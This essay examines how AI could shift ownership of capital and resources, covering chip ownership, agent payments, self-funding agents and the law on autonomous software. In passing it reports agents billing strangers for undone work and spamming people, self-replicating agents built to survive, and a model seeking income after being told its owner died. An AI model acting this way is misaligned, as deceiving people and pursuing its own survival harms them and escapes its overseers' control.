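Suppose someone watches political arguments for 40 minutes and then wishes they had gone to bed. The next evening, they fix a tap with the help of a ten-minute repair video. A recommendation system trained to maximise viewing time will learn to show them more arguments. That computing serves a human impulse and an advertiser, but the viewer would have preferred something else.

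Moravec predicted that companies would learn to steer their customers. That would be a much more capable version of this system, and he did not think it would require malice.

It is harder to show how much harm current systems do. Wenger cites Gallup surveys in which the US depression rate rose from 10.5% in 2015 to 18.3% in 2025, and among adults under 30 from 13% in 2017 to more than 26%. Recommendation systems spread during those years, but other things changed too. Wenger also blames the loss of jobs and beliefs that used to give people meaning, and the surveys cannot show how much each cause contributed.

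A different problem is that a company could raise what customers will pay by turning some of them away. In the experiments on exclusion, people's offers doubled although the product was the same. A company that did this would give each buyer something they wanted, but part of the product's value would come from other people going without.

AI could also help people protect their attention, for example by reading a user's feed and passing on only what the user would be glad to have seen. In a post on his blog Continuations, Wenger accepts that machines may soon supply almost unlimited attention, and asks what it will be directed at. The answer depends partly on who pays. If the user's subscription is the developer's only income, the assistant has to find a washing machine the user will be happy with, or the developer loses a subscriber. If manufacturers pay as well, the developer earns more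 when the assistant recommends the manufacturer that pays most. WPP Media forecasts that sellers will spend more than $100 billion a year on adverts in AI answers by 2030.

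## Whether people keep their share of the capital

The income from computing power goes to whoever owns the chips, whether advertisers, subscribers or other firms pay for it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter gives somewhat lower figures of about two-thirds and 60%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

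These counts only loosely track legal ownership. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and lenders can take chips as security for a loan, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. But most investors and lenders are companies with shareholders of their own, so ownership eventually traces back to people.

### From chips to people

Google's chips belong to its parent company, Alphabet, and Alphabet belongs to its shareholders. Using the shareholdings listed by Simply Wall St, a site that compiles company data, the 5 million H100-equivalents divide like this:

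| Shareholder | Share of Alphabet | Slice of the chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, mostly funds | 65.3% | 3.3 million |
| of which Vanguard | 7.9% | 400,000 |
| General public | 24.2% | 1.2 million |
| Insiders | 10.0% | 500,000 |
| of which Sergey Brin | 5.9% | 300,000 |
| of which Larry Page | 3.2% | 160,000 |

Vanguard and similar firms hold shares for savers, so a nurse whose pension is in an index fund probably owns a small share of Google's chips without knowing it. But Google's founders, Brin and Page, hold 52% of the votes with about a tenth of the ownership, because their shares carry ten votes each, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal.

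Nearly all AI computing power ultimately has human owners, but a small group holds most of it and most people own almost none. In 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded stock held by households, and the next 9% owned 39%, according to figures collected in Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). About 42% of Americans own no stock at all. In early 2026 the bottom half of households held 1.1% of household-owned stock and mutual fund shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

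### Ownership as a pension

People start out owning almost everything, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued for many years that this is enough to support them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he reasoned that if machines did most of the work, the wealth of people who owned land or companies that build or supply machines would grow about as fast as the economy. Even a small part of that wealth would pay for a comfortable life. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) guessed that such an economy might double every month. At that rate, $10,000 of shares that kept pace with the economy would be worth about $41 million after a year. But people with no assets, insurance or charity to rely on could starve.

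People may worry that capable machines would simply take their property. Hanson replied that people rarely rob their own retirees, and compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues that a retiree mostly needs neighbours who respect property, and that their other values matter much less. It adds that robots could not easily discard the law protecting people if they also used it to settle disputes among themselves. *Chalmers Reply #2*, on the same blog, proposes enforcing retirement and bequest contracts so widely that later generations would fear breaking them, because doing so might undermine other contracts too.

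In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive notes that the other forty-nine states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's private and state wealth, roughly $1 trillion. Guive argues that they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next and stop investing. Russia's Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation from 1918, and Lenin gave up the attempt within a few years as the economy collapsed.

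Guive describes limits to this protection. A single AI that suddenly outclassed everyone would not need anyone's trust, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly might rob people without fearing one another. History suggests that the danger is greatest when a far stronger society arrives from outside, as when British settlers took Tasmania. Amazon is far more powerful than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but both operate under the same legal system, and the man keeps his cart. Guive therefore expects human property to be much safer if AIs join the economy gradually.

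A legal system can change even if everyone respects it. A commenter under Hanson's post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. Without stealing anything, they would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive and charge market rates to everyone born later.

Law also protects a person's property, but not the share of the economy that property represents. A family that has kept the same farm since 1800 owns a far smaller part of its country's wealth than it did then, even though nothing was stolen from it.

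### What happened to the landowners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the opposing case in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, starting with the landed aristocracies that faced the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and were in the best position to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without any violence.

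Beren argues that people who started with much less overtook the landowners because the new wealth came from new kinds of capital. Farmland earned a fairly predictable return, while a cotton mill was riskier but could earn far more, and its owner could build another. The next great source of wealth could be something that nobody can buy shares in yet.

Buying a slice of everything, as people do now with index funds, would not have fully protected a landowner from this, because much of the growth happens in firms that do not exist yet or have no shares for sale. A mill owner could begin with a small loan, reinvest the profits and never need a landowner's money. Even today nobody can buy a stake in every new company in Silicon Valley.

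Landowners also failed to collect the full value of what they rented out. A lord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. But suppose a site by a river is worth £100 a year to a farmer and £1,000 to someone who wants to build a mill. Landowners who compete for tenants will charge little more than £100, and the mill's builder will keep about £900. A landowner with no competitors could charge more but would have to guess what the builder could pay. Similarly, an independent AI that rented chips from people, and knew better than they did what the chips could earn, would keep the difference between those earnings and the rent.

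Managers have the same advantage over shareholders. They know the company from inside and care about it more than an investor with stakes in a thousand firms does. Beren expects this advantage to grow when AI systems run companies in industries their investors barely understand, so people could lose practical control well before they lose legal ownership.

Finally, growth dilutes old holdings unless their owners capture all the new value. Beren thinks people will probably live much better than today even as their share of the economy shrinks. The decline could take decades or centuries, and people might keep political power longer than economic power.

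### What a small leak does

Suppose 1% of the original owners' share passes to newcomers in every round of growth. After n rounds the owners have 0.99^n of their starting share, which falls to half after 69 rounds. That takes 69 years if a round lasts a year, or about a thousand years if a round lasts as long as the world economy now takes to double, about 15 years. Beren thinks newcomers actually gain far more than 1% per round, with incumbents probably capturing less than half of all new value.

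It may be more realistic to assume that the original owners keep their existing capital and lose only some of the newly created capital to newcomers. If newcomers get a fraction ℓ of the new capital that would otherwise have gone to the original owners, and the economy grows to G times its starting size, the original owners are left with a share of G^(−ℓ).

| Leak from new capital | Economy 10 times larger | 1,000 times larger | A million times larger |
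|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |

The table contains no dates because the loss depends on how much the economy has grown. A thousandfold expansion takes 49 years at the 15.2% yearly growth of the earlier saving example, and more than 230 years at 3%. Faster growth therefore speeds up the replacement of old owners, as Beren says, but a 1% leak is quite harmless here, while a 50% leak is ruinous.

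It also matters a great deal who receives the leak. The landowners lost share to mill owners, railway promoters and workers who saved, but these were all people, so humanity's share of the world's capital stayed at 100%. Suppose newcomers take half of all new capital, and 2% of what they take goes to AI systems with no human owner. Then only 1% of new capital leaks out of human ownership. After capital grows a thousandfold, the families who owned everything at the start own 3% of it, while people as a whole still own 93%.

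An AI system starts with nothing and can't own anything unless someone lets it. The mill owner kept the £900 because the law treated him as its owner. If an AI agent makes the same bargain for a company, the profit belongs to the company. The AI could keep it only if a legislature allowed that, or if an owner gave the money away, lost track of it or was deceived. Beren agrees that there is little direct economic incentive to build agents that work for themselves, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

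Some legal scholars want AIs to be able to own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations can, because they expect this to reduce the risk of conflict with people. Guive wants AIs to have property for a similar reason, so that they would lose something if property rights collapsed. Giving AIs property would make human wealth safer from theft, but it would also create owners whose wealth could outgrow that of humans.

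Hanson's scenario suggests why AIs with property might still fail to accumulate much. Software is easy to copy, so competition among copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, a restatement of Hanson's view, people own the land, the capital and many of the robots, while the robots live on wages. For capital to leak to AIs as Beren describes, the AIs must know or be able to do something their competitors cannot copy. A trading program with a secret method, for example, might build up a fortune.

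### Patience

If AI systems came to hold some capital, their share would also depend on how much they and human owners each saved. Under the saving rule described earlier, an owner with discount factor β reinvests a fraction β of the gross total every year. Suppose β is 0.96 for human owners and 0.99 for AI-run holdings with no human owner. The ratio of AI-run to human holdings then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.96, or about 3.1%, each year.

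If AI-run holdings start with 1% of all capital, human owners have 99 times as much. The two become equal after about 150 years (ln 99 / ln 1.031), and after another 150, AI-run holdings are 99 times as large as human ones. The productivity of the machines doesn't affect this timing, because it multiplies both sides equally. With a gross return of 1.2, human capital grows by 15.2% a year and AI-run capital by 18.8%. With a gross return of 1.05, they grow by 0.8% and about 4%, and still become equal after about 150 years.

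The time to parity depends on the starting stake and the difference in patience. A stake of 10% would reach parity in about 70 years, and one of 0.01% in about 300. If people had a β of 0.98, the 1% stake would take around 450 years.

People would become vastly richer during those 150 years if returns stayed high. If land or energy eventually pushed the net return down to 1%, AI-run holdings would barely change in size while human ones would shrink by 3% a year, so eventually only patient owners would have any capital left.

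### Which investors survive

Economists have studied this kind of contest since the 1950s under the name of market selection, asking whether investors who reason badly eventually lose their money to those who reason well. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in an idealised economy, an investor's survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. The result requires complete markets, meaning that people can trade on every possible event.

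An invented example shows how more accurate beliefs can increase an investor's share of wealth. Each year one of two chip designs wins the market, and design A wins 60% of the time. One investor knows this and puts 60% of their money on A and 40% on B. Another thinks the odds are even and splits the money equally. The ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when A wins and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when B wins. Over ten typical years, with six wins for A, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2^6 × 0.8^4, or about 1.22. If both investors are equally patient, the first would go from 1% of their combined wealth to half in roughly 230 years.

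More accurate forecasts can make up for less patience. If the AI managing the patient holdings in the earlier calculation estimated A's chance at 47% while human investors knew it was 60%, the AI would lose slightly more each year from its mistakes than it gained from its patience, and people would keep their lead.

The result can fail in incomplete markets, and real markets are incomplete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which overoptimistic investors bid up the price of an asset. Sensible investors rationally respond by saving less and consuming more, and over time they lose their place in the market. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that the result holds when either the economy's resources or investors' aversion to proportional losses is bounded, but not much more widely. Massari found that in some economies with very many traders, markets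 even select against people with correct beliefs. So the theory gives good reason to expect patient, well-informed owners to increase their share of the capital, but it doesn't guarantee this.

It also applies only to owners. If an AI manages a pension fund, the gains go to the pensioners, however well it invests. Trammell and Patel expect that in the long run everyone with the same budget will get equally good AI investment advice. AI-run holdings would then have little advantage in accuracy over people who took the advice, though the advice could not make those people more willing to wait for returns.

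### When a few people own most of it

Some people are much more patient than others, and some set up trusts or foundations that spend slowly. Suppose AI-run holdings and slow-spending human trusts each start with 1% of all capital and have a β of 0.99, while everyone else owns the remaining 98% and has a β of 0.96. After about 150 years, each group has roughly a third. After 300 years, the AI-run holdings and the trusts have nearly half each, and everyone else has less than 1%. The human-held share never falls below about half in this example, because the trusts save at the same rate as the AI-run holdings.

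Trammell and Patel describe a similar concentration of wealth among people, without assuming that AIs own any. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was mostly wrong about the past, because extra capital ran into the diminishing returns described earlier and pushed wages up. Once machines can do the work themselves, extra capital no longer has these effects, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

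Income would then become at least as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The poorest half of Americans also hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their homes, which would contribute nothing to making chips or energy.

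In the past, new fortunes helped break up this kind of concentration because founders kept much of what their companies earned. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once AI systems are the entrepreneurs, because investors could then buy the founders and bequeath them. Beren expects AI-run startups to take capital away from people altogether. All three expect AIs to found future companies, but they disagree about whether anyone will own those AIs.

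The rich may also earn better returns. Private companies, which most savers cannot invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025. The larger the advantage in returns, the faster ownership becomes concentrated. Suppose the richest 1% begin with 54% of the stock, everyone reinvests the same fraction, and ordinary owners earn 20% a year. The richest 1% will own 90% after about 50 years if they earn 25% a year, or after about 245 years if they earn 21%.

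So far, the stock holdings of the top 1% of Americans have grown only slightly faster than those of the next 9%. Between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the top 1%'s stocks and mutual funds rose by 17.5% to $28.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The next 9% gained 15.8%, according to its *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Nine months is a short time, and the two groups may simply have owned different stocks. CBS News reported that the top 1% held 31.7% of all American wealth in late 2025, the highest share since records began in 1989.

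Foundations that spend slowly might also gain ground. American foundations usually have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which would slow their growth even when returns are high. At a 20% return, a foundation that spent exactly 5% would grow by about 15% a year, no faster than an ordinary owner with a β of 0.96. Trammell and Patel underrate this effect when they treat the minimum as close to meaningless when returns are many times higher than 5%, but they add that foundations can largely get around the rule.

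Their essay drew many replies. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, distinguishes two claims: that workers' share of income will fall to zero, and that a global tax on capital would then be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Either could be true without the other, and governments have other ways to spread ownership. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that property law would stay stable in a world where AI does everything, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than a world of hoarded capital.

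A commenter under the essay, who had worked on the project *Gradual Disempowerment*, cited Beren and predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. For example, Trammell and Patel's forecast of human dynasties depends on the unstated assumption that every AI will have a human owner. Even if some AIs have no human owner, the patient human trusts in the example above still keep about half of the capital, provided the law protects them and they invest as well as the AIs do.

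Ordinary families face the risk earlier, whether or not AIs own anything. A family that loses its savings today can rebuild them from wages. Trammell and Patel argue that if wages were a negligible part of income, a family that spent its capital could hardly ever recover, and neither could its heirs.

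## AI systems that earn, own and spend money

For capital to leave human ownership, an AI has to receive payment, keep the money, buy the computing power it needs and keep running without anyone taking the proceeds. Software already receives and spends tiny sums every second, but outside a few demonstrations, a person or company can still claim whatever money is left.

### How software pays software

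An AI agent can't practically pay for a single weather forecast by card, because card processors often charge a fixed fee of about 30 cents and the forecast may cost a tenth of a cent. The most widely used alternative is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The agent asks a website for data, the site replies with a price, and the agent's digital wallet pays in a stablecoin, a token worth one dollar, without anyone opening an account or approving the purchase.

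By September 2026, x402 had handled more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which cites the analysis firm Chainalysis. Most payments were for ten cents or less. The largest category was model inference, in which agents pay for answers from other AI models.

Many of these payments were not purchases. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed circle of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Faking payments is cheap because the companies that process them cover the network fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all the payments traced.

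A genuine purchase may still come from a simple script, such as one that buys the same price list every hour. Hodge (2026) tried to separate scripts from agents in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs. A loose test counted a payer as an agent if its payments were small and varied in size. A strict test also required months of activity, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller. Both tests would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing from one seller.

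| What the estimate includes | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 | $52.7 million | Hodge |
| The same, without self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers | $25.6 million | Hodge |
| Payments on Base that were not provably circular | $20.3 million | Ling and colleagues |
| Likely agents, loose test | $1.9 million | Hodge |
| Payments on Base that reached a service listed in the public catalogue | $0.19 million | Ling and colleagues |
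| Likely agents, strict test | $0.15 million | Hodge |

Hodge estimates that the agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. At $3 a chip-hour, that would be enough to rent two to five H100s, out of a world stock of about 31 million.

Other counts are also weak evidence that agents trade much. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 386,665 agent identities in a public register, but only 20,922 of them offered a service that other software could call. In a 30-day sample of x402 payments on Base, 16,892 buyers spent $639,049, or about $38 each, and there were five sellers for every buyer. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion of payments in August 2026 that leave the same kind of record as x402. But 90% of that money moved on the Arbitrum blockchain in payments averaging about $6,700, which do not resemble an agent buying forecasts. A newer protocol from the payments company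 Stripe and its partner Tempo settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

These records leave out what agents spend through company accounts and subscriptions, which is surely far more than the spending they include. In those cases a firm with human owners pays the bill and keeps the profit.

### Trading agents and automated shops

Experiments show more clearly what agents can do with money. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had copies of its model Claude trade the employees' belongings over a week. Claude first asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, and after that nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

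Anthropic also ran versions in which some people got a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model got $38 from the same buyer. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. In this experiment the extra money went to other employees. If nobody had owned the stronger agent, people could have lost money to it in the same way without noticing.

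Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. It later became profitable with a second AI setting goals and approving strategies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic supplied the premises, the money and many of the customers.

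Agents without that kind of support did much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Most were idle for more than half the time, and none earned any revenue. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another sent unwanted emails to job seekers. The laboratory paid about $2,800 for inference, or $400 per model, so an average agent paying for inference from its own $300 would have run out of money after about 54 hours.

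### Agents that pay for their own servers

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that earns money online, pays its own running costs and copies itself to other servers to survive, without human involvement. It describes such systems as a near-term possibility, but notes that today's agents usually depend on computing power that a human operator provides.

The best-known attempt to build such a system is the Automaton, software that 21-year-old developer Sigil Wen released in February 2026. It starts with a wallet, which it uses to pay for its computing. According to Bankless, it cuts its spending when the balance gets low and stops when the balance reaches zero. An Automaton that makes a profit can use some of it to start a copy of itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that this could give an AI something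 like a survival instinct, according to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*.

Another example is iLands, a platform where users create AI characters with a limited computing budget. It has about 80,000 active agents, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. In September an agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, to ask for small paid jobs. It said it had enough resources for another two and a half months. After Shevlin posted the email online, one person gave Pip $20 of work and another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. These customers were paying for novelty, so the income would probably disappear if thousands of agents sent the same email.

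In November a developer told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission to act. According to the developer, one of them opened a wallet, entered online contests and won about $5 in 30 hours, enough to rent one H100 GPU for an hour and forty minutes (OhmyNews, *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*). The developer had also connected the model to software designed to let an agent set its own schedule and edit its own code, so the setup encouraged this behaviour.

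*AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports similar behaviour in simulations, where agents that needed energy to keep running began to produce, trade and lend support without any economic instructions. This suggests that nobody has to program an agent to seek income if it needs income to survive. The simulations provide little evidence about whether the agent could find customers in a real market.

An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers would not change who owns the world's capital if it spent all its income on rent, because the rent goes to the people who own the chips. To change that, it would have to earn more than its running costs and save the difference.

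### Why software cannot hold title

Software that has the key to a digital wallet can spend the money in it, but cannot legally own that money. The law assigns property only to people and to organisations that it treats as persons, such as companies, so the money in an agent's wallet normally belongs to whoever runs the agent. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, adds that an agent without a legal sponsor cannot open a bank account or make a binding contract. Even a company or trust set up for an agent depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

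*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) reviews possible ways around this in American law. Corporations are a poor fit because Delaware and other states require every director to be human. A partnership that all its partners have left probably cannot continue, since partnerships have always been associations of two or more people.

Shawn Bayern, another legal scholar, suggested that a limited liability company might work. A person would set up the company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. The company would then have no human members, but it would still be a legal person and could own property. A model statute on limited liability companies dissolves any that have had no members for 90 days in a row. Fagan notes that this rule is not mandatory, but still thinks existing law probably prohibits entities without human managers.

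Some states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and a 2024 law in Utah forbids public bodies to grant or recognise it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Laws that only deny personhood do not clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the owner there is a company. The Ohio bill's ban on AI officers comes closer to preventing it. Adopting Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs hold property would require overturning laws like these.

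### Autonomous systems that nobody claims

An AI could also end up without an owner by accident. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects news stories, sends them to subscribers, takes their payments and covers its own bills. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related case, in which agents create further agents that nobody asked for, and suggested that nobody would own these.

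Fagan thinks ordinary property law can assign owners in both cases. Under the doctrine of accession, something that grows out of a person's property belongs to that person, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. An agent created by another agent would therefore belong to the first agent's owner. If nobody can trace that owner, Fagan thinks software on a server used by only one person or company should go to that user, and software in a large cloud company's data centre should go to the first party that gains access to it and takes charge of it.

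An agent that makes little money might not be worth claiming. Fagan suggests that governments or charities could then offer bounties for taking it over, which would also help with agents that do harm.

These rules work only if somebody can access the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which considers what happens to money-earning agents when the people behind them die, describes secure hardware that hides an agent's keys even from the person who deployed it. A court could award such an agent to an heir who would have no way to reach its money. The company hosting the agent could shut it down, but that would not recover the money.

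Today, according to the same paper, the people who deploy such agents usually hold the owner keys, set the objective and keep the surplus. One exception is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, which runs agents that have their own wallets and create digital tokens to fund themselves. These agents also produce successors, some of which have failed in the market.

### Machines as a population that needs resources

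Korinek's model of people and "artificially intelligent agents" competing for scarce resources applies to electricity as well as land. These machines need electricity as people need food, according to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business.

Suppose a translation agent earns 50 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, after its other costs. When electricity costs 15 cents, the agent has 35 cents left over and can pay for copies of itself. If the pay for translation doesn't fall and nobody builds more power stations, the copies will multiply and bid up the price of electricity until it reaches about 50 cents. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would then pay $450 instead of $135. It would get the increase back if it owned enough shares in power stations to receive the income from 900 kilowatt-hours, but a household without shares would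 have to cut back on something else.

Companies that run AI chips could already outbid most households for electricity. An H100 rented out at $3 an hour brings in about $2 for each kilowatt-hour that it and its supporting equipment use, more than ten times what American households typically pay. Most of the $2 has to cover the cost of the chip, but once a company has bought the chip, it would rather pay a high price for power than switch the chip off.

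This kind of competition does not require machines to own anything. Korinek gives Google and Facebook as the clearest present-day examples of artificially intelligent agents, because they absorb growing amounts of the economy's resources to maintain and improve themselves. He estimates that this part of the economy grew at double-digit rates over a decade while the rest almost stagnated. But both companies have human shareholders, so their growth mainly reflects wealth moving between people. Korinek expects humanity's share of resources to fall only in later scenarios. In work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, he imagines either rich people who enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species, or autonomous machines that break away from humanity.

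### AIs as customers

In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) writes that technology billionaires hope to replace customers who have lost their jobs by selling energy, memory, network access and processing power to AIs. The AIs would earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on what they need to do the work. Sellers would have trillions of AI customers in place of nine billion human ones. Rushkoff doubts that the technology will get that far and expects a market correction.

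The scheme doesn't account for the customers that the companies hiring the AIs also need. Suppose an insurance company pays its agents $100 and they spend it all on computing. The cloud company now has the $100, but the insurer still has to sell policies. If its customers are people without incomes, it cannot keep paying the agents. If the employer makes chips instead, the cloud company can spend the $100 on chips, and the chip maker can pay its agents again. Rushkoff's scheme therefore needs a closed production loop like the steel and robot companies described earlier. The AIs could be workers and customers in that loop without owning any of it.

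Stinson's test for final demand, the buyer's intention, also works for agents. Suppose an agent receives $100 for translating a manual and uses $60 of computing to do it. The $60 is a cost of serving the people who read the manual. The other $40 could go in several directions:

| What happens to the $40 | Kind of spending | Whose want it serves |
|---|---|---|
| The owner withdraws it and buys dinner | Final | The owner's |
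| The agent spends it on finding more translation work | Investment | Future readers', and the owner's if there is one |
| The agent pays to stay switched on between jobs | A running cost if someone owns the agent, final if it exists only to survive | The owner's, or nobody's but the agent's |
| The agent searches for large prime numbers that nobody asked for | Final | Nobody's but the agent's |

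Almost all the agent spending that analysts can see today belongs to the first step, the $60. Inference is the largest item, and FintecDaily lists data and search services next. An agent would buy these to do a job for someone. The Automaton comes closest to the survival case, since Bankless describes its purpose as survival rather than completing tasks, although a programmer chose that purpose.

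In Project Deal, an employee told an agent to buy itself something for less than $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a gift to itself. The money came from the employee's budget, so this was still a person's spending.

Agents that shop for people can also distort final demand. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent never knows its user's preferences perfectly. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user the same snowboard the user already owned. In a large market, such mistakes mostly cancel out if they are random and independent. But if millions of agents run on one model that favours a particular marketplace, prices there will rise even though no buyer prefers it. People still own the money and receive the goods, but what firms produce reflects what people want less accurately.

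### Who gains from an agent without an owner

The company behind the translation agent has no reason to let it keep the $40. Most firms that build or hire agents are in the same position, which is the strongest reason to expect human ownership to last.

Companies that sell computing have different incentives, because it doesn't matter to them whether a person or an agent pays the bill. An agent that spends all its income on staying active is a good customer. An iLands agent shuts down when its budget is gone and restarts only when someone adds money. The project behind the Automaton also offers a marketplace where agents can buy computing. Such businesses would gain from large numbers of agents that keep their earnings and spend them on computing.

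An ownerless agent could also compete on price. With no owner expecting a profit, it could charge only its costs, say $60 for a translation that a company sells for $100. An agent that did this could survive indefinitely but would accumulate no capital, and one that charged more would lose much of its price advantage.

People might also disown an agent deliberately. Cowen worried that someone could program an AI to do their bidding, renounce ownership to avoid tax, and keep using its services. Disowning an agent would also appeal to anyone who wanted it to do something illegal. In both cases the agent would still work for a person, who would lose the legal right to its money but might keep control of it in practice.

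Mistakes are harder to estimate because nobody counts abandoned agents. Hodge notes that public registers let people declare ownership of an agent, but most do not. Many agents may therefore already be hard to trace, although somebody still pays for them.

Companies could also give up control gradually. A firm might first let an agent buy data for a few cents, then renew software contracts, then hire other agents. Each step would save staff time. Some payment systems try to keep a person involved. Google's protocol, for example, checks that a user authorised the agent's purchases. *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (Tomar, 2026) reports that India's payments authority is developing a similar system and that Singapore has run trials. With x402, by contrast, no person approves individual payments, and most are too small to trigger the checks that banks apply to larger transfers.

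The firm would still own the agent and its money. The agent would run on its own only after an event such as the company closing or its only owner dying, and then only until its wallet was empty or somebody claimed it.

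## When people own the machines but no longer direct them

A company that lets AI agents buy data, renew contracts and hire other agents keeps its machines and its profits, but its staff no longer direct the work. This may do no harm. Someone who hires a good architect makes fewer decisions about the house and usually gets a better house. Handing over decisions becomes a problem when the work drifts away from what the owner wanted and nobody notices, or when people notice but can no longer change it.

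### Small errors in a long chain

When a household buys bread through a shopping agent, that agent orders from a grocery's agent, which orders from a bakery's agent, which orders flour from a mill's agent. The chain runs back to the software in a fertiliser plant, and each step turns one instruction into another. Alexander's worry on Slate Star Codex that small departures from the instructions could add up over a hundred layers can be quantified.

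Suppose every layer spends 99% of the money it receives on what the previous layer wanted and 1% on something else, such as software upgrades that nobody needed. After a hundred layers, 0.99^100, or 37%, of the spending still serves the household. Small changes in accuracy make a large difference:

| Along a hundred layers | Share still serving the original aim |
|---|---|
| Each layer keeps 95% | 0.6% |
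| Each layer keeps 99% | 37% |
| Each layer keeps 99.9% | 90% |
| Each keeps 99%, and a check at every tenth layer removes all the error so far | Never below 90% |
| Each keeps 99%, and the same check removes only half the error | Never below 82% |

Ten checks along the chain help as much as making every layer ten times more accurate. But the checker has to compare the work with what the household wanted, because comparing it only with the last instruction would miss everything that went wrong earlier.

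Errors about quantity can compound or cancel. If the household wants 100 loaves and every layer orders 1% more than it was asked for, the hundredth layer makes 270. If each layer is equally likely to order 1% too much or 1% too little, the total usually ends up within about 10% of 100. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to err in the same direction. Errors about the kind of thing wanted rarely cancel, because buying the wrong flour doesn't correct the wrong packaging.

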